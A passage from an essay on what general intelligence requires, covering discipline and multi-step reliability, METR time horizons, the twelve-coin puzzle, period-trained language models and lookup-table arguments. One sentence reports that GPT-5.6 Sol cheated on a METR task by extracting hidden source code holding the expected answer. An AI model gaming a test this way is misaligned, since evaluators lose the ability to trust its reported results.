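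Angela Duckworth and Martin Seligman (2005), in *Self-Discipline Outdoes IQ in Predicting Academic Performance of Adolescents*, followed 164 American eighth-graders. In the autumn, the researchers measured self-discipline by combining ratings from the pupils, their parents and their teachers with a test in which each pupil could keep a dollar or return it and get two dollars a week later. Self-discipline had a correlation of 0.67 with final grades, compared with 0.32 for IQ.

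The school had selected its pupils partly on earlier grades and test scores. Such selection narrows the range of IQ, which tends to weaken its correlation with other measures. School grades depend on homework and punctuality as well as problem-solving, so the study is better evidence about who does well at school than about who can solve hard problems.

Effort may also affect IQ scores. In *Role of Test Motivation in Intelligence Testing* (2011), Duckworth and colleagues combined experiments that randomly chose some people to receive a reward for doing well on an intelligence test. The rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points, and by more among people who had scored low to begin with. In a second study, observers watched recordings of about 250 boys taking an IQ test and rated how hard they tried. Adjusting for these ratings weakened the link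 between the boys' IQ scores and how they fared later in life, especially outside education.

Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac disputed the size of the effect in *Effort Impacts IQ Test Scores in a Minor Way* (2022). In several studies of healthy adult volunteers, they found that effort made only a small difference to scores. Both results could be right for the people tested. A bored schoolboy can raise his score a lot by trying, whereas an adult who volunteered for a test is probably trying already. If so, a lack of effort can hide a person's ability, but extra effort soon stops raising the score.

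Keith Stanovich distinguishes cognitive ability from thinking dispositions. IQ tests mainly measure ability, which is how well a person can process information when doing their best on a clearly defined task. Dispositions are habits such as collecting evidence before deciding, considering alternatives and distrusting the first answer that comes to mind. A person can have high ability and rarely practise these habits.

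Stanovich illustrates the difference with a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her. More than 80% of people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Stanovich says that most people can work through both possibilities when told to, but few do so on their own.

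Many of the people who get this puzzle wrong have the data and skill to solve it, but lack the habit of checking whether the missing fact makes a difference. Telling them to check is enough to replace that habit. The puzzle therefore supports the view that discipline is separate from data and skill, and that people can lack it even when they have both.

### A hundred steps

Small differences in reliability become large ones when a problem is long. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 0.99^100, or 37%, of attempts. With 99.9% accuracy it completes them in 90% of attempts. More generally, if the chance of getting a step right is p, the chance of getting t steps right is p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the number of steps an agent can complete with a chosen probability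 s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed with 80% probability | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it allows problems ten times as long.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, and that any mistake ruins the whole attempt. None of this is quite true of real work. Suppose an engineer chooses the wrong method for one problem in 100 and gets every step of it wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. Her accuracy per step is 99%, yet she completes 99% of her problems. If one mistake makes others more likely, as when a tired person begins to hurry, accuracy falls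 as the work goes on, and long problems may be harder than accuracy on the first few steps suggests.

Checking improves the chance of success most. If the engineer makes a mistake at 1% of steps but finds and repairs nine out of ten, 0.1% of her steps stay wrong, and she completes 100 steps correctly 90% of the time. She could also reach 90% by making five complete attempts without repairs, each with a 37% chance of success, but only if she can recognise a correct result and start again after a failure. A team sending a probe to Mars can rerun a calculation five times but can't launch five probes, so it has to find its mistakes as it works.

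A check is useful only if it catches mistakes that an agent missed while doing the work. An engineer who confuses two units and rechecks her arithmetic with the same confusion will get the same wrong answer. A colleague or a measurement is more likely to expose the mistake.

### Execution in AI models

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models can carry out a task of many steps without mistakes when they are given the plan and the data they need. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

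Accuracy also fell as the task went on, whereas people usually get better at a task as they repeat it. To find out why, the experimenters varied the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) handled a long, correct record almost perfectly, but past errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to continue a text also tend to continue a pattern of mistakes.

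Models that reasoned at length before each answer were not affected by mistakes in the record of their earlier answers, possibly because they didn't refer back to it. Telling the other models to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

Another test measured how many steps of addition each model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5, released in 2025, managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step, although a model can add numbers in groups, so it may not perform the steps one after another.

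These models had the tool, the data and the skill for a single step, so their failures on longer runs were failures of discipline. But perfect discipline is easy when someone else has decided the steps. A few lines of ordinary code could add the same numbers without a mistake, and nobody would call that code generally intelligent.

### How long a task AI models can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on more varied work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers time human experts on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.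 Both measure how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it.

METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to figures quoted in the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The first is 5.5 times the second. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal mistake, the ratio would be 3.1 (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8), however accurate the model was.

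This is likely because tasks of the same length differ in other ways. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Occasional failures look like slips, which checking might fix. When a model fails the same task at every attempt, it more likely lacks a skill or a tool.

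Horizons have grown quickly since then, and METR now has difficulty measuring them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% reliability, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are that long (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). At 80% reliability, Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours (Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). The ratio between its two horizons is therefore at least four, still above the 3.1 that constant, independent risks would give.

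For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) found that in one task the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. This showed a kind of persistence, but it was directed at getting a passing score.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. METR's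 post about the same research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the individual steps. On this evidence, much of the progress up to early 2025 was in discipline.

AI agents do less well on the everyday work of AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. After adjusting OpenAI's figures for unclear instructions and faulty tools, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes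 at OpenAI.

These figures are not directly comparable with METR's. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas colleagues at a company rely on earlier discussions and may disagree about whether a job is finished. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so they probably took longer than someone who already knew the project. Still, METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so at least part of the difference is probably real.

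In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. In one of them, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). More careful checking would help a model little on such a task unless it could also tell a useful evaluation from a useless one.

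## What input data allow and forbid

An agent can have the right tools and skills, check every step, and still fail because it lacks a fact. Sometimes a better reasoner would have deduced that fact from what was already known, but in other cases nobody could have. An old coin puzzle shows the difference precisely.

### Twelve coins

A shopkeeper has twelve coins that look alike, and she knows that one is counterfeit and either heavier or lighter than the rest. She wants to find it and learn whether it is heavy or light. She has only a two-pan balance, which shows which side is heavier but not by how much.

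Any of the twelve coins could be the false one, and it could be heavy or light, so there are 24 possibilities. A weighing has three possible outcomes, because either pan may go down or the two may balance. Two weighings have 3 × 3 = 9 outcomes, so some outcomes must fit more than one possibility. After two weighings, even a genius's best guess would be right in only 9 of the 24 cases, or 37.5%.

Three weighings, which have 27 possible outcomes, are enough. The shopkeeper numbers the coins and weighs coins 1 to 4 against coins 5 to 8.

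- If the pans balance, the false coin is among 9 to 12. She weighs 9, 10 and 11 against 1, 2 and 3, which she now knows are genuine. If these balance too, coin 12 is false, and weighing it against coin 1 shows whether it is heavy or light. If they don't, the tilt shows whether the false coin is heavy or light, and weighing 9 against 10 shows which of the three it is.
- If the left pan goes down, one of coins 1 to 4 is heavy or one of coins 5 to 8 is light. She weighs 1, 2 and 5 against 3, 4 and 6. If they balance, 7 or 8 is light, and she compares those two. If the left pan goes down, 1 or 2 is heavy or 6 is light, and she compares 1 with 2. If the right pan goes down, 3 or 4 is heavy or 5 is light, and she compares 3 with 4.
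- If the right pan goes down in the first weighing, she follows the same steps with heavy and light exchanged.

Having enough outcomes doesn't guarantee that a method exists. Thirteen coins give 26 possibilities, fewer than the 27 outcomes of three weighings, but three weighings can't separate them. The last two weighings can separate at most nine possibilities, so no more than nine can be left after the first. If she puts four coins or fewer in each pan and the pans balance, at least five coins remain, which makes at least ten possibilities. If she puts five or more in each pan and one side goes down, at least ten possibilities remain.

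The general rule comes from information theory, which measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Since *n* bits can distinguish at most 2^*n* cases, separating *N* equally likely hypotheses takes at least log2 *N* bits. The coin puzzle requires log2 24, or about 4.58 bits. A weighing supplies at most log2 3, or about 1.58 bits, so two weighings supply at most 3.17, which is too few, while three can supply up to 4.75. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It*, applies the rule to intuition in *Einstein's Arrogance*. Someone with 19 bits of evidence can't pick out one target in a million by intuition, because 19 bits distinguish at most 524,288 cases.

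The rule limits what a solver can learn from new data, but *N* depends on what she already knows. Suppose the shopkeeper knows that the local forger always uses a light metal, and that three of her coins came straight from the mint. Only nine possibilities remain, and two weighings are enough. She weighs three suspect coins against three other suspects to find which group of three contains the light one, then weighs one coin from that group against another. Someone who watched the same two weighings but didn't know what she knew could be sure which coin was fake in only four of the nine cases.

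### Three frames of a falling apple

People have long disagreed about how much prior knowledge lets an agent infer from a small amount of data. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, and transmit about four million bits over six or seven weeks. Scientists study the resulting picture for years and develop two theories, one of which is that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, they show gifted students the first 32 rows of the picture and test how well their models predict the other 224. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and it fits the five-dimensional theory but not its rival.

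Yudkowsky argues that people extract very little of the information in what they see. He claims that a superintelligence that had seen three webcam frames of a falling apple would have come up with general relativity (Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time) as a hypothesis, though perhaps not its leading one.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a reply by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, grants that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot, perhaps including that the world has three dimensions and that objects can accelerate. But each further frame adds less, and none of them shows why the apple accelerates. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the superintelligence would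 have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lies out of view.

A film of two apples would make things worse, because they would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. titotal points out that when Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind, a setup nobody would build by accident. titotal also shows readers pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both were generated by software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

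The two writers are partly discussing different claims. Yudkowsky says that general relativity would be on the machine's list, while titotal asks whether the machine would have grounds to believe it. But they also disagree about how much prior knowledge narrows the hypotheses, and Bayes' theorem shows why that matters so much here. The odds between two theories after an observation are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two theories. General relativity and a plain rule of constant downward acceleration predict practically the same frames, so the ratio is 1. A reasoner who starts out thinking the plain rule is a million times likelier will still think so after three million frames.

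The result then depends on the starting odds. Yudkowsky appeals to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could calculate, gives simpler ones more weight and drops those that the data contradict. He thinks the laws of physics are simple enough to start with a fair amount of weight. According to titotal, a preference for simplicity favours the rival hypotheses, which are simpler still and need no gigantic hidden object. In the apple example, titotal's argument is stronger, because nothing in the frames would make general relativity more probable than those rivals. Solomonoff induction also requires unlimited computing power, so it describes what the data permit rather than what any agent could do with them.

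Einstein is a better example for Yudkowsky's argument. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein had almost no observations that called for a new theory of gravity, apart from a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which he used only as a final check. Einstein looked at what the known laws had in common. Under those laws, a person in a closed room cannot tell how fast the room is moving, and Einstein thought the person should not be able to detect its acceleration either. This requirement ruled out most candidate theories before he compared any of them with observations. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein still relied on data, but that the data were about other laws and he used them unusually well.

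Those laws came from centuries of experiments on light, electricity and motion, and a webcam pointed at an apple records none of those experiments. Armchair reasoning was also less reliable than the story suggests. In 1911 Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of starlight by the Sun, and he did not correct the figure until 1915. Yudkowsky himself warns that people remember whoever reached the truth from the least evidence and tend to forget the armchair reasoners who were wrong.

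Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, doubts that any kind of generalising from data explains Einstein's discovery of general relativity. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, the Google DeepMind researcher points out that astronomers had already explained Mercury's anomaly by a hidden planet, which they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have added the planet too. Zahavy credits Einstein's thought experiment about a person in free fall who no longer feels gravity, and concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions. Many other physicists in 1907 had the same data as Einstein, so a difference in data can't be why he found the theory and they did not.

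Finding a theory is also a different problem from establishing that it is true. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing the Sun would bend twice as much as on a Newtonian estimate. Astronomers needed an eclipse in 1919, and much better instruments later, to confirm it. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) makes the same point about quantum gravity. Physicists have several mathematical frameworks that combine gravity with quantum theory, but no experimental evidence that favors one over the others. An AI might add a better framework, but no reasoner can settle which is true until somebody makes an observation that distinguishes them.

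### Models that have read only old books

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself, as Einstein did by 1915. Such a model would have the prior knowledge of an educated person of the time, which the webcam machine lacks.

This test doesn't work on a modern model, because the model's training data contain the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. A model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation, for example Einstein's account of moving bodies or Lorentz's, which kept the ether. Three of the five cases were historical and two were invented. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when the names were visible, but only 48%, about chance, when they were hidden. Even then, it got relativity right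 every time, apparently because it recognised the formula.

Asking a modern model to imitate writing from the past doesn't help much either. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found such imitations unconvincing. Disclaimers, such as not being familiar with something "as of 1914", spoiled up to a fifth of some models' answers. The study concludes that only a model trained from scratch on old text is sure to be free of later ideas, though its own small model, trained on books from 1880 to 1914, wrote less fluently.

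Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest such model they knew of, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. They suggest testing whether it can arrive at later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines or the 1942 patent for photocopying, but they report no result for these. They did test their pre-1931 models on computer programming, which didn't exist in 1930. Given a few examples of Python code, the models wrote some correct programs, all either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

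That is a long way from relativity, and a failure at relativity would also be hard to interpret. Talkie did worse on standard tests than an otherwise identical model trained on the modern web, even after the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Badly scanned text is probably one reason. Models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on transcriptions by people.

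A success would raise the opposite worry, that the answer had leaked into the training text. Old books carry modern introductions and footnotes, and catalogues misdate documents. Levine and colleagues filtered their text, yet their model still produced information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the training text for the standard version of GPT-1900, another period model, also included some text written after 1900, so its developer trained a stricter version for experiments on discovery.

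Researchers look for leaks by measuring how much descriptions of dated events surprise a model. Talkie's surprise increases after 1930, as it should. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds direct questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a model that correctly answers a question about 1950 must have been trained on later text. Either check could miss a single paragraph about relativity. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, found that surprise rose after 1840 even in models whose training text did not stop there, including one trained on a collection that contained the history used in the test. A rise in surprise therefore doesn't prove that later text was excluded.

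The person who marks the test can also add information to the result. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) places discoveries on a small frontier of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it. If a model proposes a thousand theories and an examiner who knows the answer picks out the right one, the examiner has supplied about ten bits of information (log2 1,000 ≈ 9.97), so a fair test would make the model choose the theory itself.

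Other designs avoid old text. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates known discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary, so that a model is less likely to simply recognise them. *InquiTree* (2026) compares how AI agents handle research papers published before and after the end of their training data, and reports that they struggle with the newer ones. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, according to the Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (iXBT, 2026). Those problems called for known methods, so they tested skill more than discovery. The one problem that no model solved was to recover an equation from a curve, and its wording was ambiguous. If several equations fitted the curve equally well, more reasoning would not have helped.

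### Whether data belong in the bundle

The obvious objection to including data in the bundle is that they describe the problem's situation, not the agent. A third weighing lets the shopkeeper solve the puzzle, but it doesn't make her more intelligent. Storing a secret string doesn't make a program intelligent either.

But data rarely arrive without effort, and some agents are much better at getting them. Suppose the shopkeeper starts by weighing six coins against six. One side must go down, which leaves 12 possibilities, and her two remaining weighings have only nine outcomes, too few to distinguish them all. She has the same balance and the same number of weighings as before, but she fails because her first weighing could give her only one bit of information. Cavendish's apparatus is a grander example of choosing a measurement well. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026)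 includes this ability in its proposed test of whether AI can rediscover past breakthroughs. The AI may ask for experiments, and the examiners refuse any that were impossible at the time.

Some AI models already collect data in laboratories. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes an experiment at Yale in which Anthropic's Claude controls laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and records the results. Claude can produce in one night what would take a person a week. It can do this because physicists connected the apparatus to a computer. A model without access to a laser could not obtain the same data, however well it reasoned.

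These examples show that getting data is part of intelligence, but the bundle of tools, skills and discipline already includes it. A balance or a laser is a tool, and knowing which coins to weigh is a skill. What an agent remembers can also belong to the bundle. The laws of physics that Einstein knew were tools by the definitions used here, because they applied to a whole class of problems. Researchers who measure intelligence try to control for prior knowledge for a related reason, which is that it can make a well-informed agent look like an able one. The remaining data are information about the particular problem, which is a condition for solving it rather than part of the solver.

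The argument's first premise treated data as the same kind of requirement as tools, skills and discipline. The premise holds if it is revised slightly to say that some problems require several tools, several skills and discipline together, and that no agent can solve them unless it can obtain data that determine the answer. Every agent needs such data, so this requirement can't explain why only generally intelligent agents would solve a problem, but the work of obtaining the data might. When a Mars probe falls silent, the engineers have no list of 24 possibilities to start from, so they have to think of what could have gone wrong before they can decide what to measure.

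## What it means that only general intelligence solves a problem

If a manual listed every possible fault in a probe and the right response to each, a clerk could look up the symptoms of the engineers' silent probe and send the command. Space agencies write such manuals, but only for faults they can foresee. If a manual could cover everything, there would be no problem that only a generally intelligent agent could solve. It would then be false that an agent without the full combination of tools, skills and discipline has no other route to the solution, which is the argument's second premise.

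### A stored reply to everything

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes an extreme case of this idea. It criticizes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, people can type only so much, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team that lists every conversation in which the second speaker's remarks make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

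The machine would give sensible replies for the whole hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Both sides accept that an unintelligent machine could answer the judge's questions, which casts doubt on the claim that only general intelligence can do so.

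Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, but the machine also lacks general intelligence in the sense of a wide range of abilities, since it can only converse. He then extends the design to a robot. If sense organs can register only a finite number of patterns in a given time, programmers could in principle store a response to every possible sequence of them. The robot would act as sensibly as a person in every situation, so it would reach a very wide range of goals. But general intelligence also requires success in unfamiliar situations, and the robot would never be in one, because its programmers would have foreseen them all.

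### Twenty numbers on a sheet of paper

The conversation machine could not be built, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test has room for about 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. This is a fair defence of his own thesis, but the "only" claim is about which agents can actually solve a problem, so it matters whether the machine could be built.

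The computer scientist Hector Levesque pressed this point in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), which replaces conversation with a problem whose size is easy to calculate. A man who can't add sits in a room with a book. Somebody passes him a sheet of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to pass back their sum.

One book he might use, Book A, lists the answer for every possible sheet. He turns to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, and so on through twenty levels. Each number can take 10^10 values, so the book needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to hold 10^100 entries. A table with 10^20 entries, about the most that anyone could store when Levesque was writing, would cover only one sheet in 10^180.

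Book B is a pamphlet with a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and instructions for adding the columns from right to left and carrying. It works for every sheet, and Levesque argues that a man who memorised it would have learnt to add. He also considers a compromise, a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. Its user would still have to enter the numbers one after another and keep track of the carries, so he too would be adding, in a number system with ten billion digits instead of ten. Levesque concludes that once a table is too large to store, the solver has to take the problem apart and combine the pieces.

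Adding twenty numbers takes a method, but not general intelligence, since a pocket calculator can do it. Levesque thinks that open-ended conversation must be at least as hard to fake as addition. That is plausible, but the comparison rules out only crude tricks such as a table. A compact program might still converse well and do little else. Block had suggested combining stored replies with simple tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which answered "You don't agree with me" with "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" He thought this hybrid might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread questions, though he conceded that tricks only postpone the point at which the table becomes too big.

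The size of a program can therefore be evidence about how it works. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a forum post, points out that a table could reproduce any finite record of correct answers, but an examiner who knows the program's length can rule out a table too large to fit in it. A program that fits in a megabyte and adds every sheet correctly isn't looking up the answers.

But anyone who knows which sheet is coming needs only a table of twelve digits, just as a pupil who has seen the exam paper needs to memorise only its answers.

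A problem that seems to require a method may need only fast guessing, enough time and a way to check each guess. For example, the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers is always less than 200 billion. A machine that can't add, but makes a billion different guesses a second and immediately finds out whether each is right, would get the answer in at most 200 seconds.

Without limits on time, memory and foreknowledge, a solver that lacks general intelligence could solve any problem with a finite list of possible answers by storing the answers or guessing repeatedly. The claim that only general intelligence solves a problem must therefore state those limits. It must also limit the number of attempts, because a solver may have years to think but only one chance to act.

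### Search without understanding

Natural selection also works by trial and error, but it keeps partial successes and builds on them. It has produced wings, eyes and the beaver's instinct for building dams, all of which solve hard engineering problems. The claim is more useful if it covers processes like this as well as agents. Natural selection doesn't strictly contradict a claim about agents, because it acts toward no goal and so isn't an agent. But someone who said that only general intelligence could produce a flying machine would still be mistaken, because natural selection produced birds.

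The claim that only general intelligence solves a problem then depends on limits such as the time and number of trials allowed. Natural selection needs an enormous number of trials, and each intermediate version has to do well enough to leave descendants. It cannot save a failing design for use a million years later. A space agency that must land one probe on Mars within a decade can't work this way, although it can test thousands of designs in a simulation if it has an accurate one.

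Some human technology may also improve without anyone understanding why it works. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, tested this with a wheel that had a movable weight on each of its four spokes and rolled down a sloping one-metre track. Students in Lille each had five attempts to make it roll faster by moving the weights. They worked in chains of five, and everyone after the first person saw the previous participant's last two settings and the resulting speeds.

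Two things determine how fast the wheel covers the track. It gains speed more easily when the weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start when they shift its centre of mass off the axle in the right direction. After their attempts, the students judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Five pairs tested whether they understood the effect of the weights' distance from the hub, and the other five tested whether they understood the effect of the centre of mass.

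In the 14 chains that passed on only settings and speeds, the average speed on a participant's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement. The average score on the test of understanding barely changed, from 4.60 out of ten to 4.47.

In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. The wheels improved at a similar rate. Most theories were incomplete or irrelevant, and only six of the 56 people who inherited one received a theory that covered both causes. People who inherited a theory about distance from the hub understood that cause better and the other one worse. They mostly built balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see what an unbalanced wheel would do.

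The finding about understanding is less certain than the finding about speed. Students taking the test could answer "no difference", which was always wrong. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how a group in Lyon, suspecting that this option had distorted the scores, rebuilt the apparatus and wrote longer tests without the option. They found that understanding did increase along the chains. A third experiment, in Gothenburg, had 90 participants. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) report that it reproduced the general results from Lille, but they argue that the design measures what people do and reveals little about how they think.

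The students in Lille also didn't search at random. Each of the four weights had 12 possible positions, which gives 12^4 = 20,736 settings, and a chain could try only 25 of them. Derex and colleagues found that participants favoured settings with the centre of mass at the hub or in the upper right of the wheel, where it helps the wheel to start. They apparently had useful intuitions that they couldn't turn into correct answers on the test. Similarly, in an earlier computer experiment reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) compared people with simple learning programs. They found that reasoning was important for producing innovations, though groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time.

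These experiments show that people can reach a good solution without having a full explanation of it, if every attempt gives a quick, clear result and they can see other people's results. An engineer who says that a problem requires understanding may therefore be right only where trials are slow, expensive or hard to judge. The experiments can't show that agents without general intelligence would have done as well, because all the solvers were people.

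### Who solved the protein problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists spent about half a century looking for a reliable way to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold, a program developed by Google DeepMind, now does this with high accuracy for many proteins, but it can't plan a journey or write a letter. It looks like a clear counterexample to the claim that only general intelligence solves such problems, because a specialist system solved one that generally intelligent people had long failed to solve.

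But people had framed the problem and decided what would count as a good prediction. The developers trained the program on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked for decades to measure. They also designed it around ideas from biology, such as that two positions in a chain that tend to mutate together are often in contact. Roitblat's objection to crediting AI models with work people have done for them seems to apply here.

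Block compares the conversation machine to a man named Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant moves are really the grandmasters', and in the same way, if the machine makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun. But Block says that if people gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours belongs to us although our parents produced us.

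AlphaFold has no general mechanism for solving problems, but it can predict protein structures that nobody has measured, so it isn't repeating answers that its developers had thought of.

Carrying out a solution is different from finding the method. When a biologist enters a new sequence, AlphaFold predicts the protein's structure without further help from its developers. The developers found the method with the help of an automatic training process that set the model's millions of parameters. AlphaFold therefore refutes the claim that only agents with general intelligence can predict a protein's structure, but not the claim that only such agents could have found a method for doing so.

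A defender of the "only" claim could credit the designers with solving both problems, but the claim would then be true of every problem that machines handle, and it would no longer distinguish a Mars mission from a heating system. No machine could be a counterexample, because every machine has designers or was built by something that had them. By the same reasoning, only general intelligence can keep a room at 20 degrees, since people invented the thermostat.

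Another objection to the rule is that it would credit natural selection, which has no general intelligence, with solving every problem that people have solved. If credit passes from a machine to the person who designed it, it should also pass from that person to whatever produced her brain.

A more useful rule is to fix the solver before choosing the problem. Everything the solver has at that moment counts as its own, whether it came from instinct, schooling, programming or training. Anyone who helps after the problem is chosen becomes part of the solver. This rule treats people and programs alike, and it credits AlphaFold with predicting a structure that nobody knew. It would also credit a lookup table with any answer it contained, so the limits on memory and foreknowledge are still necessary.

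### No agent solves everything

The small program that stores a secret string alongside its hash shows how much foreknowledge can help. Suppose the string is 256 random bits and nobody has a faster way to recover it from the hash than guessing. There are about 10^77 possible strings. A computer that had tested a trillion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have tried about 4 × 10^29 by now. The program that stored the string can print it immediately, and so could a child who had written it down.

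Selecting the strings at random after fixing the solvers removes this advantage, and the program then does no better than any other solver. A more intelligent agent would still fail, so general intelligence doesn't guarantee a solution even to a problem that is easy to state.

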